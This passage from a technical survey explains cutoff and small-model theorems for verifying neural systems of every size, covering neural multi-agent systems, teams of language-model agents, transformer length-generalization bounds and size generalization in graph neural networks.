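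The first property was that, on some run, two given agents are still alive after a certain number of steps. For two steps, two agents are enough to satisfy it. For three, four and five steps, it fails with two agents but holds with three or more. The longest check the theorem required for this property, with three agents and five steps, took 133 seconds. The six-agent checks for four and five steps, which the theorem made unnecessary, ran for more than an hour.

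The failure with two agents follows from the rules of the game, so it would occur with any network. To survive two steps, the agents must take turns guarding, which leaves each with 2 points. In the third step, either an agent guards and drops to zero, or neither guards and both drop to zero. The success with three agents, however, depends on the network, because an agent can guard only if the network makes it willing to.

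The second property was that the chosen agents survive on *every* run. It fails after one step because all the agents may rest, even if they are willing to guard, and so lose all their health. These checks were slower because of the abstract agent. The slowest check to finish, for three chosen agents and five steps, took about 37 minutes, and some others had not finished after an hour.

The bounds do not depend on the size of the network, but the abstract system does. With five levels of health and three percepts, an agent has at most 15 local states, so the zero-one agent has at most 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 states. For a 16-bit agent, the maximum is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 1. Each agent also evaluates the network at every step, so five steps with six agents involve 30 evaluations. By comparison, Kouvaros reports in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* that a tool for checking single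 networks can analyse some with millions of nodes.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends verification to agents whose networks have memory and to properties that have no time limit. In *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems*, Gutierrez (2026) develops a game-theoretic model of agents that combine neural and symbolic reasoning, and describes the formal foundations of such systems as still limited.

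### Teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents often work in teams, for example with some writing code and others reviewing it. They may exchange free text, know each other's names and choose whom to address. Even if each agent is a finite-state process, these abilities break premises of the theorems:

| Ability | Premise it breaks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sending free text | The token carries no message of the sender's choice | Undecidable even for one-bit messages in a one-way ring |
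| Choosing whom to address | Processes cannot choose the token's direction | Undecidable even for a blank token in a two-way ring |
| Using names | Processes are interchangeable copies of one finite template | One pair no longer represents all pairs, and a finite template runs out of names |
| Counting colleagues who agree | Agents detect which actions occurred, but not how many agents performed them | The 2024 theorem on neural agents does not apply |

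A prompt can ask a language model to act as the controller or a memory process in the ring that imitates a counter machine. If the agents follow such prompts reliably, no algorithm can decide, for every prompt, whether teams of all sizes are safe. An inductive invariant, for example, may still prove a particular team safe.

Names cause a separate problem. An agent that stores names in 16 bits can distinguish at most 65,536 other agents, so larger teams need a different template. If agents only copy names and test whether two are equal, data independence may let a check with a few names cover all names. But if an agent trusts "Alice" more than "Bob", its behavior depends on the particular names, and a check with two other names could miss a fault.

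Different roles are less of an obstacle. According to Kouvaros, cutoff methods also cover swarms with several templates, so they could cover a team with any number of writers using one prompt and any number of reviewers using another. Restricting communication can also help. In *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio verify protocols by which swarms of any size reach a consensus, using one finite model that can reproduce the behaviour of all these swarms.

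Language models usually generate text by random sampling. If a property concerns only what can happen, we can treat every possible output as a possible move. A requirement such as "the team succeeds with a probability of at least 99%" needs a different theory. Lomuscio and Pirovano observe in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that verifying such properties for all swarm sizes at once is undecidable, and they offer a procedure that settles only some cases.

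Banning direct messages and letting agents interact only through a lock on a shared code repository does not restore the premises. The lock alone satisfies the conditions for conjunctive guards, but an agent that holds it can write a comment in the code that the next agent can read. The repository then works like a token that carries a message, so the bound of k + 1 no longer applies.

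## Input length in transformers

A neural network that accepts inputs of any length also gives an instance of every size. Most language models are transformers, networks that take a string of symbols, called tokens, and produce an output at every position. A transformer replaces each token with a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, several attention heads update the list at each position by adding a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. The trained parameters are the same at every position, so one network can process three tokens or three million. The instance of size n is the network applied to strings of length n, and a counterexample is a string on which its output is wrong.

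Length generalization is a network's ability to work on strings longer than those it was trained on. Networks often lack it. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which transformers with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on adding 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones. A cutoff theorem would give a length such that any transformer that is correct on all strings up to that length is also correct on all longer ones.

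### Telling two hypotheses apart

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how large N must be for an idealized learner to identify a function from its values on all strings of length up to N. The function maps every string to yes or no. The learner is also given an upper bound c on the size of the function's description, such as the number of states in a finite automaton.

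The length complexity for c is the smallest length N such that any two different functions with descriptions of size at most c disagree on some string of length at most N. If the learner sees only shorter strings, two candidates may both fit the data, and it has to guess between them. Once it has seen all strings up to length N, only one function with such a description fits, and the learner can find it by trying descriptions in order of size.

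If two finite automata with c states each agree on every string of length up to 2c − 2, they agree on all strings. For example, one two-state automaton accepts the strings of even length, and another accepts only the empty string. Both accept the empty string and reject every string of length 1, so they first disagree at length 2, which is 2c − 2 when c = 2.

The learner needs c. Otherwise, it cannot rule out an exception at some longer string, much as the file controller failed only at the 256th reader. Chen and colleagues point out that no learner can determine when it has enough examples, even if it is told that the function accepts only finitely many strings.

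Chen and colleagues also prove that a computable upper bound on length complexity exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same function. We can see this as follows:

- Suppose we can compute a bound. To compare two descriptions, we compute the bound for the larger of their sizes and compare the answers on all strings up to that length.
- Suppose instead that we can decide whether two descriptions define the same function. There are only finitely many pairs of descriptions of size at most c. For each pair that defines different functions, we try strings in order of length until the answers differ. The longest string we need for any pair gives the length complexity.

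A computable cutoff makes the parameterized problem decidable in the same way. But a bound saves work only if we can derive it from the structure of the descriptions without settling every case first.

The equivalence is useful for showing that no computable bound exists. For instance, no algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars, which describe the syntax of programming languages, define the same set of strings. Grammars therefore have no computable bound, although for each c some length is enough. For a similar reason, some families of token-passing networks have cutoffs that no algorithm can compute.

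### Networks that can count only so far

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, obtain a bound from the structure of fixed-precision transformers, in which every intermediate number comes from one finite set, whatever the input length. From the sizes of two such networks they calculate a length C with the following property:

if the two networks give the same outputs on every string of up to C tokens, they give the same outputs on every string.

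If one network is trained and the other is a reference known to be correct, C is a cutoff for the trained network's correctness.

The proof starts from a limit on how high attention can count. An attention head computes a weighted average over earlier positions. Each position has two lists of numbers: a key, which determines its weight, and a value, which goes into the average. If 1,000 positions have the same key and value, the head adds up 1,000 equal weights to compute the average. If all numbers come from a finite set, a sum of equal positive numbers overflows once it has enough terms, and in this model the head then outputs zero. There is therefore a number r such that r positions with the same key and value have the same effect as any larger number of them. From the earlier part of the string, the network can use only a set of counts, each capped at r.

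These counts never go down, because attention reaches only backwards and a new token cannot change what the network computed at earlier positions. Each new token either raises some of the counts or leaves them all unchanged, so the network behaves like a finite automaton that can stay in a state for any number of tokens but never returns to a state it has left. No network of this kind can track whether arbitrarily long strings contain an even number of a's, because it would have to keep switching between two states.

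To compare two networks, we can run their automata side by side and add one more state, which the combined automaton enters as soon as the outputs differ and never leaves. In a shortest string on which the networks differ, every token changes the combined automaton's state. If a token didn't, we could delete it and get a shorter string on which the networks still differ. Since the automaton never returns to a state it has left, the string cannot be longer than the longest possible chain of state changes, and C is an upper bound on the length of that chain.

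Henry and colleagues illustrate this with two simple networks. The first outputs 1 once the string has begun with a and later contained a b. The second also requires another a after the b. If a and b are the only tokens, the combined automaton needs four states:

- the network has read nothing yet
- the string consists only of a's so far
- the string began with b, so neither network will ever output 1
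- the outputs have differed

On the string aaaab, the first network outputs 1 at the last position and the second outputs 0. The first a and the b change the state, but the three a's between them do not. Deleting those three a's gives ab, the shortest string on which the networks differ. The longest chain of state changes also has length 2.

The proof resembles the one for conjunctive guards, with tokens deleted instead of processes. The counterpart to the monotonicity lemma is that two networks that differ on a string also differ on every longer string that begins with it, because later tokens do not affect earlier outputs. Comparing the networks on strings of exactly C tokens is therefore enough.

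### How large the bound is

Henry and colleagues calculate C in two ways, and the theorem holds for the smaller result. The first formula comes from adding up how often the counts can rise. Let v be the number of values in the finite set, L the number of layers, D the length of the list at each position, and h the length of each head's keys and values. There are vʰ possible keys. For each key, the head needs to know how often each of the v numbers has occurred in each of the h places of the value, which makes h × v^(h+1) counts. The heads in one layer have D places between them, so a layer has D × v^(h+1) counts, and each count can rise r times. Adding the second network, marked with primes, and one final step into disagreement gives

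C₀ = r(L·D·v^(h+1) + L′·D′·v^(h′+1)) + 1.

The second formula depends on s, the number of different tokens, instead of on D and h. It uses the fact that a statement about the past can contain further statements about the past, as in "there was an earlier b, and before it an a". Each layer adds at most r levels of such nesting. While the network reads a string, the set of true statements up to a given depth can change only a limited number of times, and this leads to

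C₁ = (rL + s)! / ((rL)! · s!),

where L is now the number of layers in the deeper network.

For example, if h = 64 and each number takes up 8 bits, so that v = 256, then v^(h+1) is 256⁶⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁶. The table is for two networks of this kind, each with 12 layers, D = 768 and r = 128.

| Different tokens | C₀ | C₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10¹⁶² | 1,181,953 |
| 26 | 8 × 10¹⁶² | 2 × 10⁵⁶ |
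| 50,000 | 8 × 10¹⁶² | about 10²⁹⁹⁸ |

Even the smallest of these is far too large to check completely, because there are 2¹’¹⁸¹’⁹⁵³ strings of that length. Henry and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their results, which show how the required length grows but do not give realistic numbers for particular tasks and networks.

Some of this growth is unavoidable. Henry and colleagues construct a network that outputs 1 at every position from the second onwards, and another that does the same until a sum overflows and then outputs 0. If the overflow happens after k tokens, the finite set needs roughly 4k values. The two networks agree on all strings of up to k + 1 tokens and differ on all longer ones. Any correct bound must therefore grow at least in proportion to v. A similar construction shows that the bound must also grow in proportion to the number of layers.

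Yang and colleagues prove that the length complexity of fixed-precision transformers is exponential in the size of the network, and that strings of exponential length are sometimes necessary. Their example is a one-layer network with p-bit numbers that accepts the strings with at least 2^p a's. On strings shorter than 2^p, it gives the same answers as a network that rejects every string. For p = 32, the two networks first differ on a string of more than four billion tokens.

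Their upper bound comes from a small-model theorem. They translate the network into a temporal formula whose operators refer only to the past. Any satisfiable formula of this kind is satisfied by some string whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the formula. The formula can be exponentially larger than the network, so the bound is exponential in the size of the network.

Exponential bounds can differ greatly in size. With 8-bit numbers, the networks that accept 2^p a's first differ from the rejecting network at length 2⁸, while C₀ contains the factor 256⁶⁵, which is 2⁵²⁰. So a correct bound for a particular size of network could be much smaller than C.

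A very long string can have a short description, such as "a, four billion times". *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) uses this to reduce the number of strings a learner needs. It covers two classes of tasks, one of which is exactly the tasks that fixed-precision transformers can perform. For these tasks, it is enough to consider strings whose compressed form has polynomial length in the size of the program that defines the task. There are at most exponentially many such strings, whereas the number of all strings up to an exponential length is doubly exponential. An exponential number of strings can still be too many to check.

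### Random strings and training experiments

A training set usually contains only a small sample of the possible strings. Henry and colleagues therefore prove a version of their theorem for random strings. Suppose two networks differ on at most a fraction ε of all strings of up to K tokens. If K is at least

s(C + ln(1/ε) + √(ln²(1/ε) + 2C·ln(1/ε))),

then for any larger length M, they differ on fewer than 3ε of all strings of up to M tokens. For example, with two different tokens, a chain length of C = 100 and ε = 1%, K has to be 271.

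The proof again uses the combined automaton. Whenever the automaton is in a state it can leave, at least one of the s tokens makes it leave, so a random token does so with probability at least 1/s. After somewhat more than sC random tokens, the automaton has very probably reached a state it can never leave. If the networks have not differed by then, they never will.

The guarantee concerns strings in which all tokens are equally likely at every position, which is very different from ordinary text. It also doesn't rule out a disagreement on any particular string, so a network that fails on one specific instruction could easily stay below 3ε.

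Henry and colleagues combine this result with a bound on the number of examples a learner needs. Their main learner tries random parameters until the network fits every example. With two possible tokens and C = 20, a random string of 20 tokens may have a one in a million chance of taking the automaton to the end of its longest chain, so the learner may learn nothing about long strings from most examples. A random string of 40 tokens has at least a one in two chance. Doubling the length of the examples therefore reduces the number of examples the theorem requires by a factor of at least 500,000.

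They test these predictions by training ordinary transformers with 32-bit numbers on three families of tasks, each of which gets harder as k increases:

- *Alternation:* has the string begun with a and contained at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's?
- *Alphabet:* have all k letters of the alphabet occurred?
- *Induction:* which of the k letters have followed the current letter earlier in the string?

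They ran each configuration with ten random seeds and kept only the networks that fitted their training data perfectly. As predicted, larger values of k required longer training strings and more examples. Longer training strings could also make up for having far fewer examples, even when the test strings were five times as long as the training strings.

The size of the trained network had little effect, although both formulas for C grow with it. The formulas may therefore set C too high for large networks that learn simple tasks. The experiments support the predicted trends but do not test C itself. With 32-bit numbers, the sums would overflow only at lengths far beyond the ones Henry and colleagues tried, and the networks learned by gradient descent, not by guessing parameters at random.

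### Networks that can compare any two counts

When the input is short enough that no sum overflows, a transformer can do more than the theorem about C assumes. For example, a head can test whether a string contains more a's than b's by giving each a the value 1 and each b the value −1 and checking whether the average is positive. A fixed-precision transformer cannot do this for strings of every length. Researchers therefore also study a model that computes the sums inside attention exactly, using a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length, and keeps all other numbers at a fixed precision.

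These networks can compute exactly what can be computed in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting earlier symbols. For example, Yang and colleagues write a program that checks nested brackets, where a opens a bracket and b closes one. It accepts a string if the number of a's minus the number of b's is between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end, so the brackets match and are never nested more than four deep. The program's first layer compares the counts at each position, and its second layer checks whether the comparison held at every position.

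Fixed-precision transformers correspond to a restricted version of C-RASP that can add counts and compare the total with a constant but cannot subtract one count from another. This version can express "at least five a's" but not "more a's than b's".

For full C-RASP, Yang and colleagues prove that there is no computable bound on length complexity, even for programs with two layers. The same is true of two-layer transformers with exact sums in attention. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists. Yang and colleagues turn any equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string exactly when the string spells out a solution:

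1. Break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z.
2. Let the number of times a letter occurs stand for the value of a variable. To check x + y = z, the program adds the counts of x and y and compares the total with the count of z.
3. Check each multiplication with a specially arranged string, described below.
4. Join the strings for all the small equations with separators, and require each variable to have the same count everywhere.

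For 3 × 2 = 6, the string is

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y,

where the spaces are only for readability. It contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The program has to make sure that every block of z's has three letters, but it can only count from the beginning of the string, not from the beginning of a block. The capital letters solve this problem. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at every Y, there must be as many Z's as z's. At the first y, this forces the first block to have three letters. At the first Y, it forces the next block to have three as well, and so on to the end. Further comparisons keep the letters in the right order.

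The resulting program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If there is no solution, it gives the same answer on every string as a program that rejects everything. With a computable bound, we would know how far to search for a disagreement between the two programs, and we could then decide whether any given equation has a solution, which is impossible.

Some short C-RASP programs accept only very long strings. One checks solutions of x² = 61y² + 1 with y > 0. The smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049, and every string the program accepts must contain at least x² copies of some letter, which is more than 3 × 10¹⁸. Other equations require even longer strings, and in the worst case the required length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size.

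This result does not contradict the theorem of Henry and colleagues, because real computers use a fixed number of bits. It helps explain why their bound is so large. The bound is finite only because sums eventually overflow, and until they do, a network may be able to compare counts as a C-RASP program does. Any correct formula for C must take the precision of the numbers into account.

### Results for one and two layers

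Some smaller classes of networks and programs have bounds even if they can compare counts. Chen and colleagues consider one-layer programs that accept a string of zeros and ones if

a × (number of ones) − b × (length) − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. On a graph of the number of ones against the length, each program draws a straight line and accepts the strings above it. Two programs differ if some string falls above one line but not above the other. Chen and colleagues prove that if there is such a string, there is one whose length is at most proportional to T². This still allows very long strings, since a 32-bit constant can be in the billions.

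In their two-layer programs, the first layer runs K tests at every position, each checking whether the share of ones so far exceeds a given threshold. The second layer then checks a weighted combination of how often the tests succeeded. For these programs, the bound is T raised to a power proportional to K.

This does not conflict with the uncomputability result for two layers, because the programs cannot add a constant to a comparison. They can test whether more than half of the letters are ones, but not whether the ones outnumber the zeros by more than four. In a long string, a difference of four letters hardly changes the proportions. Yang and colleagues prove that such programs cannot recognize the nested brackets from their example. The encoding of multiplication also depends on exact differences, such as having exactly one more y than Y.

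Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, require only approximate agreement. They show that for certain transformers with one or two layers, there is a length N such that any two networks whose outputs differ by at most ε on all strings of up to N tokens differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε on all strings. Their proof replaces a long string with a short one that has nearly the same effect on both networks. For example, if a task depends only on the proportions of different tokens, six zeros and four ones can replace a string of a million tokens with 60% zeros and 40% ones. With two layers, the order of the tokens also matters, so the proof selects random stretches of the long string that roughly preserve how the proportions change along it.

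In the two-layer theorem, a small change in the numbers inside the network can change its output only by a limited amount. Yang and colleagues think this is why the theorem doesn't contradict theirs. The multiplication string requires testing whether two large counts are exactly equal, which seems to need a network whose output can jump.

Izzo and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. As the test strings became longer, the error levelled off, at a lower value when the training strings were longer. This fits the theorem. However, an approximate guarantee may not be enough for a yes-or-no decision, because a small error can move an output across the threshold.

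A computable bound also exists for transformers with unique hard attention, in which each head takes information only from the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over positions. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether such a network accepts any string at all is EXPSPACE-complete. That is, an algorithm can decide this using memory exponential in the size of the network's description, and no problem solvable within that limit is harder. Two of these networks can be combined into one that accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree, so an algorithm can also decide whether they are equivalent. The bound then follows from the theorem of Chen and colleagues, though the check may require far too much computation to carry out.

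### Deployed models and their context windows

A deployed transformer has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can process at once. The window's length is a cutoff because no input can exceed it. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of only 1,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ strings. A theorem improves on this trivial cutoff only if its bound is smaller than the window's length. For a network with the dimensions in the table and the same vocabulary, C is about 8 × 10¹⁶².

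Even if checking all strings of ten tokens could prove a language model correct, there would be about 10⁴⁷ strings to check. Besides a small bound on length, a practical check would need a way for one string to stand for many others, as two data values can stand for all possible messages in a buffer.

The theorems also need a reference to compare the model with. To prove a trained network correct, the theorem of Henry and colleagues requires a second fixed-precision transformer that is known to be correct, or at least a known limit on the size of one. A reference is available when the specification is simple. If a network should never output 1, for instance, the reference can be a network that always outputs 0. For a task such as summarizing a document, nobody has such a reference. A program recovered from the trained network would show what the network does, but someone would still have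 to decide whether that is correct.

The formulas for C assume that the network has no positional encodings, which are numbers that represent each token's position. Most language models use some form of them. If an encoding distinguishes odd positions from even ones, the network can alternate between two states for as long as the string continues, so the argument that it never returns to a state it has left no longer works. Henry and colleagues partly address this by adding heads that can reach only the last W tokens, which multiplies C₀ by WL + 1. They do not extend C₁ to such networks, and they leave other kinds of positional encoding to future work. The one-layer theorem of Izzo and colleagues allows encodings that repeat at regular intervals, but the length it requires grows with the seventh power of the interval.

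## Networks built or trained so that a bound applies

The length C for transformers is so large partly because it must cover every pair of networks of a given size. Researchers can prove more useful guarantees for networks whose structure they choose, or whose training rules out most alternatives. Much of this work concerns networks that run on graphs, where the instance of size n is the network applied to a graph with n nodes.

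### One set of weights for every size

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node of a graph. Each layer combines the lists of a node's neighbours, for example by adding them, and uses the result to update the node's own list. Every node uses the same weights, so the network can run on graphs of any size. Renumbering the nodes rearranges the outputs in the same way, a property called equivariance.

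Equivariance greatly reduces the number of weights. Suppose a layer turns n numbers into n others, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Without symmetry, the layer has n² weights. If it is equivariant, output i must have the form

a·xᵢ + b·(x₁ + … + xₙ),

which has two weights, whatever n is. Levin and Díaz (2023), in *Any-dimensional equivariant neural networks*, show that the number of weights also stops growing for many other symmetries, including rotations. One can therefore train a network at one size and calculate its layers for every other size.

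The calculated network may still be wrong at the other sizes. For example, the sum of a list of three numbers always equals three times the average, but for a list of six it equals six times the average. Training on lists of three therefore cannot determine whether a network should learn the sum or three times the average. Levin and Díaz report networks that were very accurate at the training size but had errors 10¹⁰ times as large at others.

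They therefore add a condition called compatibility. The designer specifies which inputs of different sizes are equivalent, and the network must give equivalent outputs for them. For example, if a list is equivalent to the same list with a zero added, b must be 0 in the layer above, because otherwise the new position would have the output b·(x₁ + … + xₙ) instead of 0. In tests on five functions, compatible networks had much smaller errors at other sizes, but the error still grew substantially with size for the function that finds the direction a matrix stretches most.

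Compatibility doesn't provide a cutoff. For example, one function multiplies the entries at every choice of four positions in a list and adds up the products. It is compatible because adding zeros to the list doesn't change the result. On lists of up to three entries it matches the function that always gives 0, but on the list 1, 1, 1, 1 it gives 1.

### Small inputs that approximate large ones

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) explains that compatibility gives a guarantee only for larger inputs that are exactly equivalent to a training input. If the network is also continuous, so that similar inputs have similar outputs, the guarantee extends to larger inputs that are close to a training input.

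Suppose f and g are functions of lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and that only proportions matter, so repeating every entry equally often changes nothing. To measure the distance between two lists, we repeat their entries until both have the same length, sort them and average the differences. Suppose also that changing a list by a distance δ changes f and g by at most Lδ. If a long list x is within δ of a short list y, and f and g differ by at most ε on short lists, then

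|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − g(y)| + |g(y) − g(x)| ≤ ε + 2Lδ.

We can approximate a list of a million numbers by sorting it, dividing it into 100 equal groups and keeping only the median of each. The resulting list of 100 numbers is within 0.005 of the original. If L = 1, two functions that agree on all lists of 100 numbers therefore differ by at most 0.01 on the original list. The same argument works for lists of any length, so 100 is an approximate cutoff.

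Levin and Chandrasekaran extend this approach to graphs, sequences and other kinds of input in *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* (2026). They compare large inputs through small random samples. For example, two large graphs are close if random selections of nodes from each tend to have similar connections. For several classes of continuous functions, they calculate how quickly the largest disagreement on inputs up to size n approaches the largest disagreement at any size. These classes include some graph networks and transformers that ignore the order of their inputs. The theory requires that a finite number of inputs can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. The proof for token-passing networks similarly needed a finite number of views.

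*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker guarantee by bounding the difference between a network's average loss on training inputs of one size and its expected loss on infinitely large inputs. The bound shrinks as the training inputs become larger and more numerous, but it does not rule out a large error on a particular input.

They also show that the network must suit the task. They compare networks that process each element of a set separately and then add the results, average them or take the maximum. Averaging generalized best to larger samples when the networks were trained to estimate a statistic of the distribution behind a sample, while taking the maximum worked best for finding the greatest distance of any point from the origin.

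Many of the safety properties discussed earlier do not depend on proportions. Mutual exclusion holds if one of three processes is critical but fails if two of six are, even though the proportion is the same. We could instead represent idle processes by 0 and critical ones by 1, and treat lists as equivalent if they differ only in the number of zeros. A network that adds up its inputs can then count the critical processes. But no short list of zeros and ones is close to a list of a thousand ones, so the argument that gave an approximate cutoff of 100 no longer works.

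### Verifying graph networks

For graph networks that give yes-or-no answers, one can sometimes prove an exact bound. Suppose every node has at most d neighbours and the network has L layers. Information travels one edge per layer, so the output at a node depends only on nodes at most L steps away. If the output at some node of a large graph is wrong, we can delete all nodes further away without changing it. A counterexample therefore needs at most

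1 + d + d(d − 1) + … + d(d − 1)^(L−1)

nodes. With three neighbours per node and two layers, that is 10 nodes. This small-model theorem applies if the smaller graph is still a permitted input, and if whether the output is wrong depends only on the part of the graph that we keep. The bound fails if nodes can have any number of neighbours, or if the network has a readout, a step that combines information from all nodes at once.

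Other results show which verification problems algorithms can solve, even without such a simple bound:

- *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022) proves that verification is impossible for some classes of input and output requirements and possible for more restricted ones. It leaves the classes between them open.
- *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024) translates graph networks into logical formulas. Several verification problems are decidable if the activation function, which a network applies to its intermediate numbers, has a bounded range. For another activation function, some of these results fail.
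- Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, consider networks that store each number in a fixed number of bits. An algorithm can verify them with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, and no problem solvable within that limit is harder.
- *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) concerns such networks with a readout. Verification is still possible in principle, but at a very high computational cost.

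### Training a network to carry out Bellman–Ford

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest path from a source to every other node of a graph whose edges have lengths. It stores a distance for each node, initially 0 for the source and a very large number β for the others. In each round, every node v takes the smallest value of

(distance of u) + (length of the edge from u to v),

where u is either a neighbour of v or v itself, with an edge of length 0. After K rounds, each node has the length of the shortest path from the source with at most K edges.

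*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph network with a similar structure. In each layer, a small feed-forward network processes each neighbour's numbers together with the length of the connecting edge. The layer then takes the minimum of the results, and another small network calculates the node's new numbers. The network can carry out Bellman–Ford, but it can also compute many other functions that training has to rule out.

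The simplest version has only one layer and five weights. Ignoring the cases in which an intermediate number is cut off at zero, it computes

new distance = c × min(a × distance + b × length + p) + q.

This is a Bellman–Ford round if ca = cb = 1 and cp + q = 0. Eight training graphs, each a path with one or two edges, are enough to force the weights close to these values. For any ε between 0 and 1, if the error at every node of these graphs is below ε/20, the error at any node of any graph is at most ε times the correct value, plus ε.

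For larger networks, Nerem and colleagues use the loss

average error on the training graphs + η × number of non-zero weights.

If the network has L layers and each small feed-forward network has m, then K rounds of Bellman–Ford require P = mL + mK + K non-zero weights, where K is at most L. The lowest possible loss is therefore ηP. The training set must include certain small graphs, and M is the total number of nodes in the training set that the loss covers. Suppose training brings the loss to within ε of ηP, where

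0 < ε < η < 1/(2MP).

Then, on every graph whose edge lengths are not negative and add up to less than β,

(1 − Mε) × correct value ≤ output ≤ (1 + Mε) × correct value,

where the correct value is the result of K rounds of Bellman–Ford. For example, if K, L and m are all 2 and M is 100, then P is 10 and η must be below 0.0005. A loss within 0.0001 of the minimum then guarantees an error of at most 1% on graphs of every permitted size.

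The penalty on non-zero weights is what makes the proof work. One unnecessary weight would add η to the loss, which is more than ε, so the network cannot have any. Removing a necessary weight saves only η but causes a larger error on the training graphs. The network must therefore have exactly P non-zero weights, arranged so that it reduces to K rounds of the form

new distance = μ × min(distance + ν × length).

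The edge lengths in the training graphs then force μ and ν in each round close to values that make the whole calculation correct.

Because the minimum loss is known in advance, a designer can calculate how close a trained network's loss is to it. The designer can then use the loss on a few small graphs to certify the network for all larger ones.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of non-zero weights, so Nerem and colleagues penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They trained a two-layer network to carry out two rounds and report that it met the conditions of the theorem. On random graphs with 1,000 nodes, its average relative error was 0.35%, compared with 1.8% for a network trained without the penalty. When they ran each network three times in succession to carry out six rounds, the error was 0.41% with the penalty and 9.5% without it.

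Many repetitions can make the guarantee useless. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, a shortest path can have 999 edges, so a two-round network has to run 500 times. If each run can be wrong by 1%, the errors can compound to make the final distance about 145 times the true one. To guarantee a total error of about 1%, each run must be accurate to about 0.002%.

The theorem also depends on knowing the algorithm in advance. The network takes a minimum because Bellman–Ford does, and the proof relies on the number of weights the algorithm requires. Nerem and colleagues suggest looking for similar theorems for other algorithms and for transformers.

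### Discrete states that one can check case by case

Small errors cannot accumulate in a network whose internal states are discrete. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) build graph networks in which every node and edge is always in one of finitely many states. Each network applies the same layer repeatedly, and each attention head passes each node a message from only one neighbour.

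Edge lengths and other numbers can take infinitely many values, so the network stores them separately from the states. They affect the states only by helping to choose between neighbours whose states have equal priority. For example, a node might take its message from whichever of two such neighbours has the shorter edge. The states determine whether the network keeps a number, moves it, adds it to another or increases it by one.

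This design lets one prove that a trained network is correct on graphs of every size. With a single attention head, a node's next state depends only on its current state and the message it receives, which comes from one neighbour in one state. With five node states, for example, there are at most 25 combinations. One can run the network on each combination and check that it produces the same new state as the original algorithm. The states of edges and the operations on numbers need similar checks.

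One must also check that each node chooses the right neighbour. The network marks the neighbour with the best number, such as the shortest edge, and this mark should make the node more likely to choose that neighbour. There are only finitely many states, so one can test this for every pair of states. If all the checks succeed, the network makes the same move as the algorithm at every step, so by induction it gives the same result on a graph of any size.

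Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained discrete networks to carry out six graph algorithms, including breadth-first search and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The networks were trained on graphs with at most 16 nodes and made no mistakes on test graphs with up to 1,600. In the largest shortest-path tests, a conventional network found the right answer for 84.5% of the nodes but solved no graph completely. Manual checks then proved the discrete networks correct for graphs of all sizes. A single network could also learn all six algorithms.

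This success required training the networks on the algorithm's correct state after every step and giving them the number of steps at run time. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried training networks on breadth-first search, which explores a graph in layers of increasing distance from the source, without providing the intermediate states. None of these networks achieved a perfect score. The best ones used their k states to label the first k layers, so they failed on nodes further away.

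They argue that a network with only two node states and two edge states would have to generalize if it passed a sufficiently varied test, because it would have too few states to label the layers. In length complexity, a limit on description size serves the same purpose.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trains a neural controller, extracts a discrete model by a fixed rule and checks that this model agrees exactly with the target algorithm. The resulting certificate covers the extracted model. Applying it to the network itself requires further assumptions, for example that the network's continuous values stay close enough to the discrete states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks need no such assumption because they use the discrete states when they run.

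### Making tokens interchangeable

Designers can also build a form of data independence into a network. A language model normally learns a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, so it may treat two names differently even when they are interchangeable in the task. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024) aims to design embeddings so that renaming such tokens in the input only renames them in the output, and so that new names can be added after training.

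One application is finding runs that satisfy a temporal formula. The formula "a now and b next" has the solution "a, then b". Swapping a and b in the formula should also swap them in the solution. A network that has learned this task with two symbols should then be able to use four.

If the symmetry is exact, there are far fewer inputs to check. Suppose an input has places for three names, chosen from 1,000. There are a billion ways to fill them, but only five patterns of equality: all three names are the same, all three are different, or just one of the three pairs matches. Checking one example of each pattern is enough.

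The number of patterns still grows with the number of places, reaching 115,975 for ten places, so interchangeable tokens bound the number of names but not the length of the input.

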